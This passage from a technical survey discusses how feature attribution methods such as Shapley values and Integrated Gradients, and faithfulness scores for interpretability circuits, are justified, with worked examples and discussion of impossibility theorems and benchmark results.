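Han and colleagues generalize this in their no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least d. To prove this, we take the input where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least d by definition, so we can choose a neighbourhood that stretches from x₀ to that input. In the example, the best single line is 2x − 0.5, which is off by 0.5 at x = 0, 1 and 2, so d = 0.5. The gradient's line is off by 4 at x = 0, and occlusion's line is off by 1 at x = 1.

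The theorem adds little to the fact that a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, and the bad neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody cares about. Han and colleagues' experiments are more informative. They trained neural networks to predict countries' life expectancy and tested how well each method identified unimportant features. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when those features were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. The choice of test therefore largely determined which methods did best.

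Han and colleagues choose among methods by testing whether the explanation of a linear model returns that model. For 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 4), the gradient gives the model's weights, (2, 1). Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP give (2, 4) from a zero baseline, so they fail the test. But the completeness, linearity and dummy axioms require (2, 4). Even for a linear model, the choice of attribution depends on what it is for. The weights show how much the output would change if each feature increased by 1, while (2, 4) divides the output of 6 between the features.

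### Building up from indicator functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and a continuity condition gives Gradient × Input plus a remainder bounded by the model's curvature. The bound is loose for strongly curved models. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, it is at least 1.4, while the model's output is 1. The axioms are therefore restrictive mainly for nearly linear models, where most people would accept something close to Gradient × Input anyway.

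Their alternative starts with indicator functions, which return 1 inside a region and 0 outside it. With two features between 0 and 1, the construction has three steps:

1. Choose an attribution for a rectangle, where x₁ must lie between a and b and x₂ between c and d. One option gives x₁ a score of d − c if it meets its condition and 0 otherwise, and gives x₂ a score of b − a on the same terms. If x₁ must be below 0.1 and x₂ below 0.9, an input that meets both conditions gets scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The condition on x₂ is nearly always true, so it explains less.
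2. Approximate the model by many small rectangles, each multiplied by the model's output there, and use linearity to add up their attributions.
3. Shrink the rectangles. The score for x₁ approaches ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy, the model's average output when x₁ keeps its value and the other feature varies.

That average is an existing measure called partial dependence. Other starting attributions lead to other known measures, including the weights of a linear model and the expected output given one feature's value. The choice among them raises the dispute over value functions again. For the copied feature in the previous section, partial dependence gives (1, 0), and the expected output given each feature gives (1, 1).

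Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but drop completeness and dummy, so a feature can get credit even if the model never uses it. For the model f = x₁ at (1, 1), the scores from step 3 are 1 for x₁ and 1/2 for the unused x₂. Subtracting the model's average output from every score fixes this, giving 1/2 and 0. But the reason for subtracting it is the dummy axiom, which the framework was supposed to do without.

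The framework gives up two axioms but adds the continuity condition, which is also demanding. If two models' outputs become nearly identical everywhere, their attributions must too. Integrated Gradients, a leading method, doesn't satisfy this condition. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model never changes the output by more than 0.01, but with a zero baseline it changes the two attributions at (1, 1) by 10 and −10.

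### A target for variable importance

Scientists often want to know how much a feature helps predict a real outcome, and use the model only as a stand-in for the data. For this purpose, *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) recommends choosing a theoretical quantity that suits the goal, then a way to estimate it, and then a statistical guarantee, such as a limit on false discoveries. Its one "minimal axiom" is that a feature has zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the outcome given all the other features.

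Suppose the outcome equals x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.6 with x₁ but no effect of its own. If we divide the outcome's variance with the Shapley value and the conditional value function, x₁ gets 82% and x₂ gets 18%, which violates the minimal axiom. The interventional value function gives them 100% and 0%, which satisfies it. The Total Sobol index also satisfies it. This index measures how much the squared error rises when we lose a feature and make the best prediction from the rest. It gives x₂ nothing and x₁ only 64%, because x₂ can partly replace x₁.

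Reyero Lobo and colleagues don't expect one index to suit every use. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area give overlapping information about its price. Someone who wants each feature's unique contribution should discount that overlap, while someone who only wants useful predictors may not. If one feature exactly copies another, either one can be dropped without losing information, so both would get zero under the axiom. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore assume that analysts have already removed duplicates.

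Defining the quantity first also clears up some apparent disagreements. One common method retrains the model without a feature, and another keeps the model but redraws the feature's values at random, given the other features. With squared error, both estimate the Total Sobol index, apart from a factor of two, and they gave similar scores in the paper's simulations, although researchers had treated them as incomparable.

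### The axiomatic reply

Defenders of axioms can reply that the critics also have to choose a task, a loss or a starting case, so the complaint about the value function applies to the critics' approach as well. For example, anyone using Han and colleagues' framework has to pick the class of simple models, the neighbourhood, the loss and the way of altering the input.

Two of the proposals above disagree about a simple case. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model uses age to correct the blood-pressure reading. Haufe and colleagues reduce this to x₁ = y − x₂, where the outcome y is independent of x₂. The best model is x₁ + x₂, which recovers y exactly. They want x₂ to get a score of zero because it has no association with the outcome, and they criticize the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and LIME for giving it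 a nonzero score. The minimal axiom requires a nonzero score because we can't recover y without x₂. If y and x₂ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the lowest possible mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5 without x₂. A scientist looking for risk factors needs the score of zero, while a clinic deciding which measurements to collect needs the nonzero one.

One explanation may also have to serve many tasks. A lender might give the same attribution to an applicant, a regulator and its own engineers. Nobody can list every use in advance, and general axioms don't require anyone to.

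Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a partial answer. They value information by how much it raises the best achievable expected payoff in a decision. One of their examples is a doctor who gets 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy that doesn't, and a fixed amount in between for doing no biopsy. Suppose an explanation divides patients into two equal groups with risks of 40% and 20%. If doing no biopsy is worth 0.5, the doctor biopsies no one with or without the explanation, so the explanation is worth nothing. If doing no biopsy is worth 0.35, the explanation leads the doctor to biopsy the 40% group, and the average payoff rises from 0.35 to 0.375.

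When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues compare explanations across a range of decision problems. If one explanation is at least as informative as another for all of them, we don't have to choose a task. But each may be better for some decisions, in which case we have to choose one. They also prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Its value therefore depends on what people fail to work out for themselves, which only experiments can measure.

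### Combining the two approaches

Kernel SHAP already combines the task-based and axiomatic approaches. It is a local approximation, but Shapley's axioms determine its weights and therefore its neighbourhood, which a purely task-based approach would leave the user to choose.

The weights that satisfy the axioms may not suit the task. With ten features, Kernel SHAP weights a copy of the input that keeps one feature 70 times as heavily as a copy that keeps five. Someone who wants to predict the output for a random subset of features should weight all subsets equally, and the best linear fit then returns the Banzhaf value. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the mean squared error over the eight subsets is 0.06 for the Banzhaf fit and 0.21 for the Shapley fit. The Banzhaf value violates completeness, but someone who only wants good predictions doesn't need completeness.

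It therefore makes sense to state the task first and keep the axioms that it supports. If the purpose is to divide a payment among the suppliers of a model's data, completeness is part of the task, and Shapley's theorem can determine each supplier's share once someone has defined the value function. If the purpose is to predict the output, the chosen loss and neighbourhood usually determine the best linear fit without any axioms. In both cases the measure is unique only after someone has made these choices, so a measure derived from a task is as well supported as an attribution derived from Shapley's axioms.

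## Do the axioms help a user predict what a model will do?

People often use an attribution to predict how a model would respond to a different input. A rejected loan applicant may wonder whether a higher credit score would help, and a radiologist may wonder whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Anyone who judges measures by a task would test attributions on questions like these. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that completeness and linearity don't guarantee better answers than random guessing.

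### Inferring behaviour from an attribution

The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a weak form of linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The weak form applies only to models that add up separate effects, and requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its own effect were the whole model. The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about. It also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, containing functions that behave near the input in whatever way the user wants to test for and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

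Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The user has two candidate descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The user sees the attribution and picks one, perhaps partly at random. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of switching to the second when that one is true. Both are worst-case figures, so they describe the model on which the user does worst. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each. The theorem is that no way of reading the attribution can do better in total:

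specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

For example, suppose a model f has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Every method that satisfies completeness gives that feature an attribution of f(2) − f(0).

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| min(2x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
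| max(1 − x, x − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

A user who sees an output of 1 and an attribution of 1 can't tell whether the output is rising, flat or falling. An attribution of 0 doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant either. The general proof likewise starts with any behaviour near the input and any attribution, then tilts the function outside the neighbourhood until the output minus the average baseline output equals that attribution. If the model has other features, the proof gives them no effect, and the weak form of linearity leaves the result unchanged.

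The obvious way to read an attribution is to expect the output to rise as the input increases if the attribution is positive, and to fall if it is negative. In the worst case, this rule is less accurate than a coin flip. It is wrong about min(2x, 3 − x) and also about max(2 − 2x, x − 1), which is rising at x = 2 but has an attribution of −1. The rule's worst-case sensitivity and specificity are therefore both 0.

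SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, so the two axioms can coexist, although Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that they cannot. Dropping completeness wouldn't solve the problem. The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out both violate completeness when features interact, but on the four models in the table they give the same attributions as the Shapley value. All of these methods compare the input with a distant baseline, which doesn't determine how the model behaves near the input.

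Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average over simple models. One case is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The attribution is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. The calculation requires the baseline to have a mean of 0, but the proposition doesn't state this condition. With a fixed baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. A user who knows that the model has this form can also work out a from the attribution's value and get the slope exactly, even when the signs disagree.

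### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. The first is recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would lead to a better outcome. In its simplest form, the user only has to decide whether to raise or lower one feature. The second is detecting spurious features, where the user has to tell whether the output changes with a feature the model should ignore, such as the watermark. The table contains examples of both problems. For recourse, x/2 and min(2x, 3 − x) require opposite changes to x. For spurious features, small changes in x don't affect min(x, 1), but x still has an attribution of 1.

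They cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem assumes continuous features, so it doesn't directly cover this case, where a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. The inference can still fail. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two criteria applies and 0 otherwise, both criteria have a Shapley value of 0 when both apply, but dropping either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

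The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions had predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing.

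The recourse results are weaker evidence than they look, because the test treated a high attribution as a prediction that raising the feature would raise the output. For the model 2x with a baseline of 0, the attribution at x = −1 is −2, although raising x raises the output. Completeness makes the sign depend on which side of the baseline the input lies. With an average baseline, many inputs lie on each side, so attributions could seem no better than guessing on this test even for a linear model, where dividing the attribution by x − x′ (the input minus the baseline) gives the slope exactly. That may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum value, since x − x′ is then never negative. The test for spurious features avoided the sign problem by using only the size of the attribution, but a feature close to its baseline still gets a small attribution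 even if the model is very sensitive to it.

This doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every way of reading the attribution, including dividing by x − x′. However, the theorem applies only to the interventional version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version. The theorem also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear. And because it concerns the worst model in a rich class, ordinary training might still produce models whose attributions help a user predict their behavior.

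Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task exactly and then querying the model. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of that range, so eleven random queries will detect a difference more than 90% of the time. They will never detect one if the output is constant. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries.

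### Completeness and local sensitivity

An earlier result shows that completeness can conflict with describing a model's local behaviour. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) consider models made of linear pieces. Within one piece, the model responds to changes in its input in the same way, so it seems natural to require the same attributions throughout. They call this requirement weak dependence and prove that no attribution method can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness.

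In their example, the model returns x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. On the upper piece it is always three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. From a zero baseline, however, Integrated Gradients gives these attributions:

| Input | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The path starts on the lower piece, where x₂ receives more credit, and x₁'s total reaches x₂'s only when the input is far enough away. Someone who used these numbers to decide which feature to adjust would choose the wrong one at (1.5, 1.5).

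The conflict is easy to see with the usual completeness axiom. The model f(x) = x has only one linear piece, but its attribution from a zero baseline must be x, which varies within that piece. Srinivas and Fleuret prove the result for a looser form of completeness, which only requires that the output can be recovered from the attributions and the input together. The weight 1 would then be an acceptable attribution for f(x) = x. But a linear piece with D inputs has D weights and a constant, and D attributions can't encode all D + 1 numbers without tricks such as interleaving the digits of two of them.

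One method gives credit to the constants inside a network as well as to its inputs. It uses the fact that a ReLU network's output equals the sum of each input times its gradient and each internal constant times its gradient. For example, a network can compute min(x, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, the method gives 0 to the input and 1 to the outer constant. These credits add up to the output, and a user would be right to infer from the 0 that small changes in x won't matter. But an applicant who wants to know which of their own features mattered may have little use for credit given to an internal constant.

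### What else the user has to know

The gradient isn't a general solution either. Bilodeau and colleagues state that it can always detect whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes, but in their proof, how small depends on the model. For any distance fixed in advance, a model can be flat at the input and still change sharply within that distance. Its gradient at the input is then 0, the same as for a model that never changes.

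Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this point in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs that was possible given the prediction alone. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and interventional SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. This remains true however many predictions one explains, because a sufficiently flexible model can match each explanation by changing only in a tiny part of the input space.

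SHAP and gradients both become informative if the user knows the model is simple enough. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients are informative if the slope is limited and can't change too quickly, but a limit on the slope alone isn't enough.

Such a limit can also make a complete attribution useful for prediction. Suppose the user knows that the slope of the one-feature model changes by at most 0.4 per unit. If the output weren't rising at 2, the slope could be at most 0.8 at the baseline, and this maximum would fall steadily to zero at 2, so the output could rise by at most 0.8 in total. An attribution of 1 therefore guarantees that the output is rising at 2. The limit rules out the other models in the first table because they have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly.

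Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it rules something out. This standard is strict, because an explanation can make one model much more likely than another and still count as uninformative. It is also lenient, because ruling out a single odd pattern is enough, even if nobody could use the explanation. The researchers consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code.

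### Rankings that change with retraining

A user may also want to predict what the next version of a model will do. The Attribution Impossibility of Caraker and colleagues, illustrated earlier with a credit model, shows that if retraining can reverse the order of two features, no single order can rank every pair of features, match each version's attributions and stay the same across versions.

When two features play identical roles in the data, it is hard to prevent equally accurate models from ranking them in opposite orders. Swapping the two inputs of any model that relies more on the first feature gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. If the training procedure doesn't favour either feature, each order should occur about half the time.

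To see how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), more than 10% of the models ranked at least one pair of correlated features in the less common order. One unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count, so 68% is not the share of rankings that are wrong. Datasets with many features also have more chances to contain such a pair. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Most of the datasets came from a benchmark collection, which may not be typical of data in use.

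Two correlated features change places only if they are also about equally important. In a breast cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and they changed places at a rate of 48% (the maximum is 50%). In data from Lending Club, a loan company, an applicant's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age mattered about three times as much.

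Lean, a proof assistant, checked the proofs, which contain 305 theorems and lemmas and rest on 16 axioms. The central impossibility result uses none of those axioms and assumes only that retraining can reverse a pair. Formalizing the work also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms. Some results about the size of the imbalance between features assume that a feature's SHAP value is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. That holds only roughly, since the ratio between the two typically varied by 35% to 66% of its average.

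The proposed remedy, averaging over retrained models, can take a lot of retraining. In simulated data, 25 models were enough to bring reversals below 1%. On the breast cancer pair, averages over ten models still changed order 45% of the time, and averages over 25 did so 30% of the time. The paper reports no reversals for averages over 50 models, but there were only 50 models to draw from, and by its formula, about 120 are needed.

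Averaging can also make predictions about a particular model worse. Suppose one version uses only income and another uses only debt-to-income ratio. The average gives the two features equal credit, but an applicant scored by the first version gains nothing by improving the ratio. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking and that SHAP correctly calculates its Shapley values. Their average describes what models trained this way tend to rely on, which is more useful to a scientist or regulator than to this applicant.

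The result applies to any attribution that retraining can reverse, so it isn't an argument against Shapley's axioms in particular. On the breast cancer data, SHAP was more stable than permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy. Reversals affected 41% of pairs under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance.

### Replies from defenders of the axioms

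Defenders can say that an attribution was never meant to predict the effect of a change. For min(2x, 3 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, so an attribution of 1 correctly accounts for the total change, as completeness requires. This is a good reply for someone dividing credit, but defenders who make it can no longer claim that an applicant can use the same numbers to decide what to change.

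Another reply, *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025), attributes SHAP's failures not to Shapley values themselves but to the standard value function, and proposes a new one based on logic. For the one-feature models above, the Shapley value is the difference between the outputs with the feature present and absent, so a new value function helps only if it changes what one of those outputs means. For example, it could measure whether fixing x guarantees the prediction. The theorem wouldn't apply then, but only because the attributions would no longer add up to the model's output minus its baseline output, as completeness usually requires.

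The most important reply is that trained models may be much better behaved than the worst case. The existing experiments don't settle this, partly because of how their attributions were interpreted. In a better experiment, researchers would choose the input changes in advance, including small adjustments and the removal of whole features, and ask participants to predict the new output. Everyone would see the model's original prediction. Some would also see Shapley values, others Banzhaf values or gradients, and others the results of querying the model directly with the same amount of computation. The researchers would tell participants the baseline and train them to use the numbers. They would also fit a statistical model to make the same predictions, to check whether the attributions contain information that people miss.

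Of the four axioms, only completeness separates Shapley values from Banzhaf values. If people predicted better with Shapley values, that would be evidence that completeness helps with this task. If direct queries did best with the same amount of computation, that would support the view of Bilodeau and colleagues that a user with a definite question should query the model directly. Running the experiment on both shallow and deep trees would also show whether attributions are more useful in practice in the cases where Günther and colleagues prove that they are informative.

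## Are faithfulness scores derived or chosen?

Uniqueness theorems support attribution methods, although the numbers these methods produce don't always help a user predict what a model will do. Researchers judge circuits by faithfulness scores, which don't seem to have such theorems. To calculate a score, a researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains, which involves at least six decisions.

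| Decision | Common options | What an argument can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Nodes or edges, at some or all positions in the text | The test should match the circuit as stated, but nothing fixes how finely to state it |
| Ablation | Zeros, an average, or a value from another prompt | The choice follows from where the task begins, which the researcher decides |
| Output measure | Difference in scores or probabilities, KL divergence, accuracy | Nothing in general |
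| Normalization | None, or a scale from the ablated model to the full model | The formula, once someone has chosen the measure and what 0 and 1 mean |
| Direction | Ablate everything outside the circuit, or the circuit itself | The choice follows from whether the claim is about sufficiency or necessity |
| Circuit size | One cut-off, or an average over many sizes | Nothing in general |

### Where arguments help

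Nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and edges are the connections between components. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that a circuit stated as a set of edges must be tested by ablating edges, and that a circuit stated for particular positions must be tested by ablating at those positions. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't settle whether to describe a circuit by its edges, heads or single neurons.

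The type of ablation depends on the task. Replacing an activation with zeros deletes everything it carries. Replacing it with an average over similar prompts, or with its value on another prompt (resampling), deletes only what varies between prompts. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Miller and colleagues would use zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and averages if it should only explain which name the model picks. Averages and resampling also keep activations closer to their normal values, which is a reason to prefer them when zeros would fit the task equally well.

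Nothing similar fixes the output measure. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as the average of any measure of how closely a circuit's behaviour matches the model's, and mentions absolute differences, squared differences and KL divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are). These measures can rank circuits differently. If one circuit is off by 0 and 3 on two prompts and another is off by 2 on both, the first has the smaller average absolute error (1.5 against 2), but the second has the smaller average squared error (4 against 4.5).

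Normalization comes closest to having a derivation. If a score must be linear in the output measure m, with a value of 0 for the fully ablated model and 1 for the full model, it has to be (m(C) − m(∅))/(m(M) − m(∅)), because only one line passes through two points. This is the formula introduced at the start, which gave 0.75 in the example there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, divide the circuit's performance by the model's without subtracting m(∅), which would give 8/10, or 0.8. They say that the metrics in their survey "are not uniquely correct". Both formulas rank circuits for the same task identically, so the choice between them matters mainly for comparing tasks.

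The score depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts, the circuit scores 3 and 1.5, and the ablated model scores 0 on both. Averaging first gives 4.5/5, or 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. If one divides first, a prompt on which the full model scores close to 0 can dominate the result.

Whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it depends on what someone claims about the circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. When everything outside the circuit is set to 0, A alone, B alone and the two together each reproduce the output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied. Ablating the circuit itself singles out the two together,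 because the behaviour survives the removal of either node but not both. In a network that needs both nodes to be 1, keeping only A leaves the output at 0, even though removing A destroys the behaviour.

### One circuit, many scores

Zhang and Nanda had already compared two types of ablation and two output measures. Miller and colleagues tested a larger set of variations and found that seven earlier studies had used seven different ablation procedures. Their main example was a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" and should continue with "Ann". The output measure is the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right and wrong names.

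The researchers who discovered the circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They had ablated nodes at particular positions, using averages over prompts with three different names. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other procedures. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, while resampling instead of averaging lowered it, as did ablating at every position. Some procedures gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. Ablating edges at particular positions fits the original description of the circuit best, and it gave a median score well over 100%.

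Even under a single procedure, the score varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on most individual prompts. Low scores are also common. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness of 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits in Gemma-2-2b and describes 0.20 as on par with earlier work. For a smaller model, the scores were either far below or far above 1.

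We can check the scores on a model whose algorithm we know. Miller and colleagues did this with tiny transformers compiled from short programs. One of these models outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. It has an edge that carries the current position to an attention head. Because the position information is the same for every input, resampling the edge doesn't change it, but setting the edge to zero removes it. The edge is therefore part of the circuit only under zeroing. An earlier study had tested search methods based on resampling against the circuit defined by zeroing, and the methods seemed to miss some edges. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit defined by resampling instead, and made all the methods work with edges, all three recovered it perfectly. So even when the algorithm is known, the correct circuit depends on whether we count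 finding the position as part of the task.

### Two areas under a curve

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark, that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help a model do a task. Others want all the components that affect the task, including those that hurt the model's performance. A circuit that scores 120% is better than one that scores 100% for the first goal, but worse for the second.

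The benchmark therefore has two metrics. Let C_k be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion k of the edges, and let f be its normalized faithfulness. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits score 1.2 at every size gets a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2, while one whose circuits always score 1 gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The two metrics therefore rank these methods in opposite orders.

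Both areas avoid an arbitrary cut-off for circuit size, but they replace it with a weighting that treats every percentage point of edges alike, so the step from 50% to 51% counts as much as the step from 1% to 2%. Mueller and colleagues measure ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% and join the points with straight lines. The circuit with half the edges then gets about 40% of the total weight, and the full model gets another 25%, although its score is always 1. The six smallest circuits, with 5% of the edges or fewer, share about 7%. People usually look for circuits because they want a small part of the network to study, so this weighting doesn't fit that purpose well.

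*Slaying the Hydra* makes this criticism and proposes averaging over the logarithm of circuit size, which gives roughly equal weight to the ranges from 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100%. It also caps scores at 1. The new score can reverse the ranking of two curves. On a grammar task, one curve rose early, while another stayed at zero until the circuit included about 1% of the components and then rose above 1. The late curve had the better CPR, 1.01 against 0.94, and a slightly better CMD. Under the logarithmic score, the early curve did better, 0.76 against 0.59. The emphasis on small sizes comes from search engines and drug screening, where the first few results matter most. That is a good reason to use the score when looking for small circuits, but it doesn't determine the exact weights.

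Researchers also have to decide how to measure a circuit's size. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, which makes circuits built from nodes look large, and they suggest this is why such circuits scored badly. Researchers must also decide what "smallest" means, since *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit. In one of its examples, removing any single component from a three-component circuit breaks it, but removing two particular components together leaves a circuit that works. Adding components doesn't always raise faithfulness. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a match on one prompt is weak evidence about the underlying algorithm, since many functions agree at a single point. It recommends a pessimistic version of the score that can't get worse as the circuit grows. This recommendation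 rests on a requirement, much like an axiom, but many scores would meet that requirement.

A benchmark also has to fix the type of ablation, and methods that use the same type have an advantage. Edge attribution patching is a search method that estimates the effect of each edge from gradients. On the GPT-2 name task, its CMD was 0.03 when it used values from other prompts, as the benchmark does, and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, and they also trained a model to implement a known circuit so that they could check the edges directly. On that model, averages did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 for values from other prompts (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

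### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether faithfulness can pick the better of two circuits. It compares only circuits of the same size, so that neither has an advantage from keeping more of the model. Four of its 14 tasks use circuits that earlier researchers had found in pretrained language models. The other ten use small models with built-in mechanisms.

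Each circuit's faithfulness score was based on the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's on 100 prompts. Behaviour was measured on 100 other prompts, usually as the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the full model. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the one with worse behaviour had the higher faithfulness score.

The first experiment used candidates made by replacing from one component to 75% of the components of a known circuit with others. This tested whether the score could fail even when no search method was at fault. One task, Greater-Than, asks GPT-2 to complete a range of years, such as 1732 to 17__, with a later year. On this task, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of the constructed pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zeros. With zeros, the circuit with the higher score did worse by an average of 26 percentage points. On the name task,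 the rates were 6.1% with resampling, 24.7% with averages and 19.5% with zeros, so neither averages nor zeros was the worst choice on every task.

The second experiment compared circuits that four search methods found. ACDC tries removing edges and keeps those whose removal matters. EAP is edge attribution patching, EAP-IG is a version of EAP that uses Integrated Gradients, and Edge-SP learns by optimization which edges to keep. The table shows the percentage of pairs misranked on the four tasks with pretrained models. The numbers in brackets are the average loss of behaviour, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit.

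| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

Even with resampling, the worse circuit had the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Scores based on differences in logits or probabilities had similar error rates. EAP-IG had the highest error rate with resampling. The uniqueness theorems for Integrated Gradients didn't prevent this because they cover how EAP-IG scores edges, not how researchers judge the finished circuit.

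However, most of the losses with resampling were small. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 test prompts with three resampled versions of each give 300 answers, so a loss of one percentage point is about three answers. Chance probably explains some of the reversals. The two measures can also rank circuits in opposite orders. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%. A circuit that gives 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but changes the answer. A circuit that gives 99% and 1% keeps the answer but has a divergence of 1.57. Someone who cares about the model's uncertainty could reasonably prefer the first circuit, which Geng and colleagues would count as worse.

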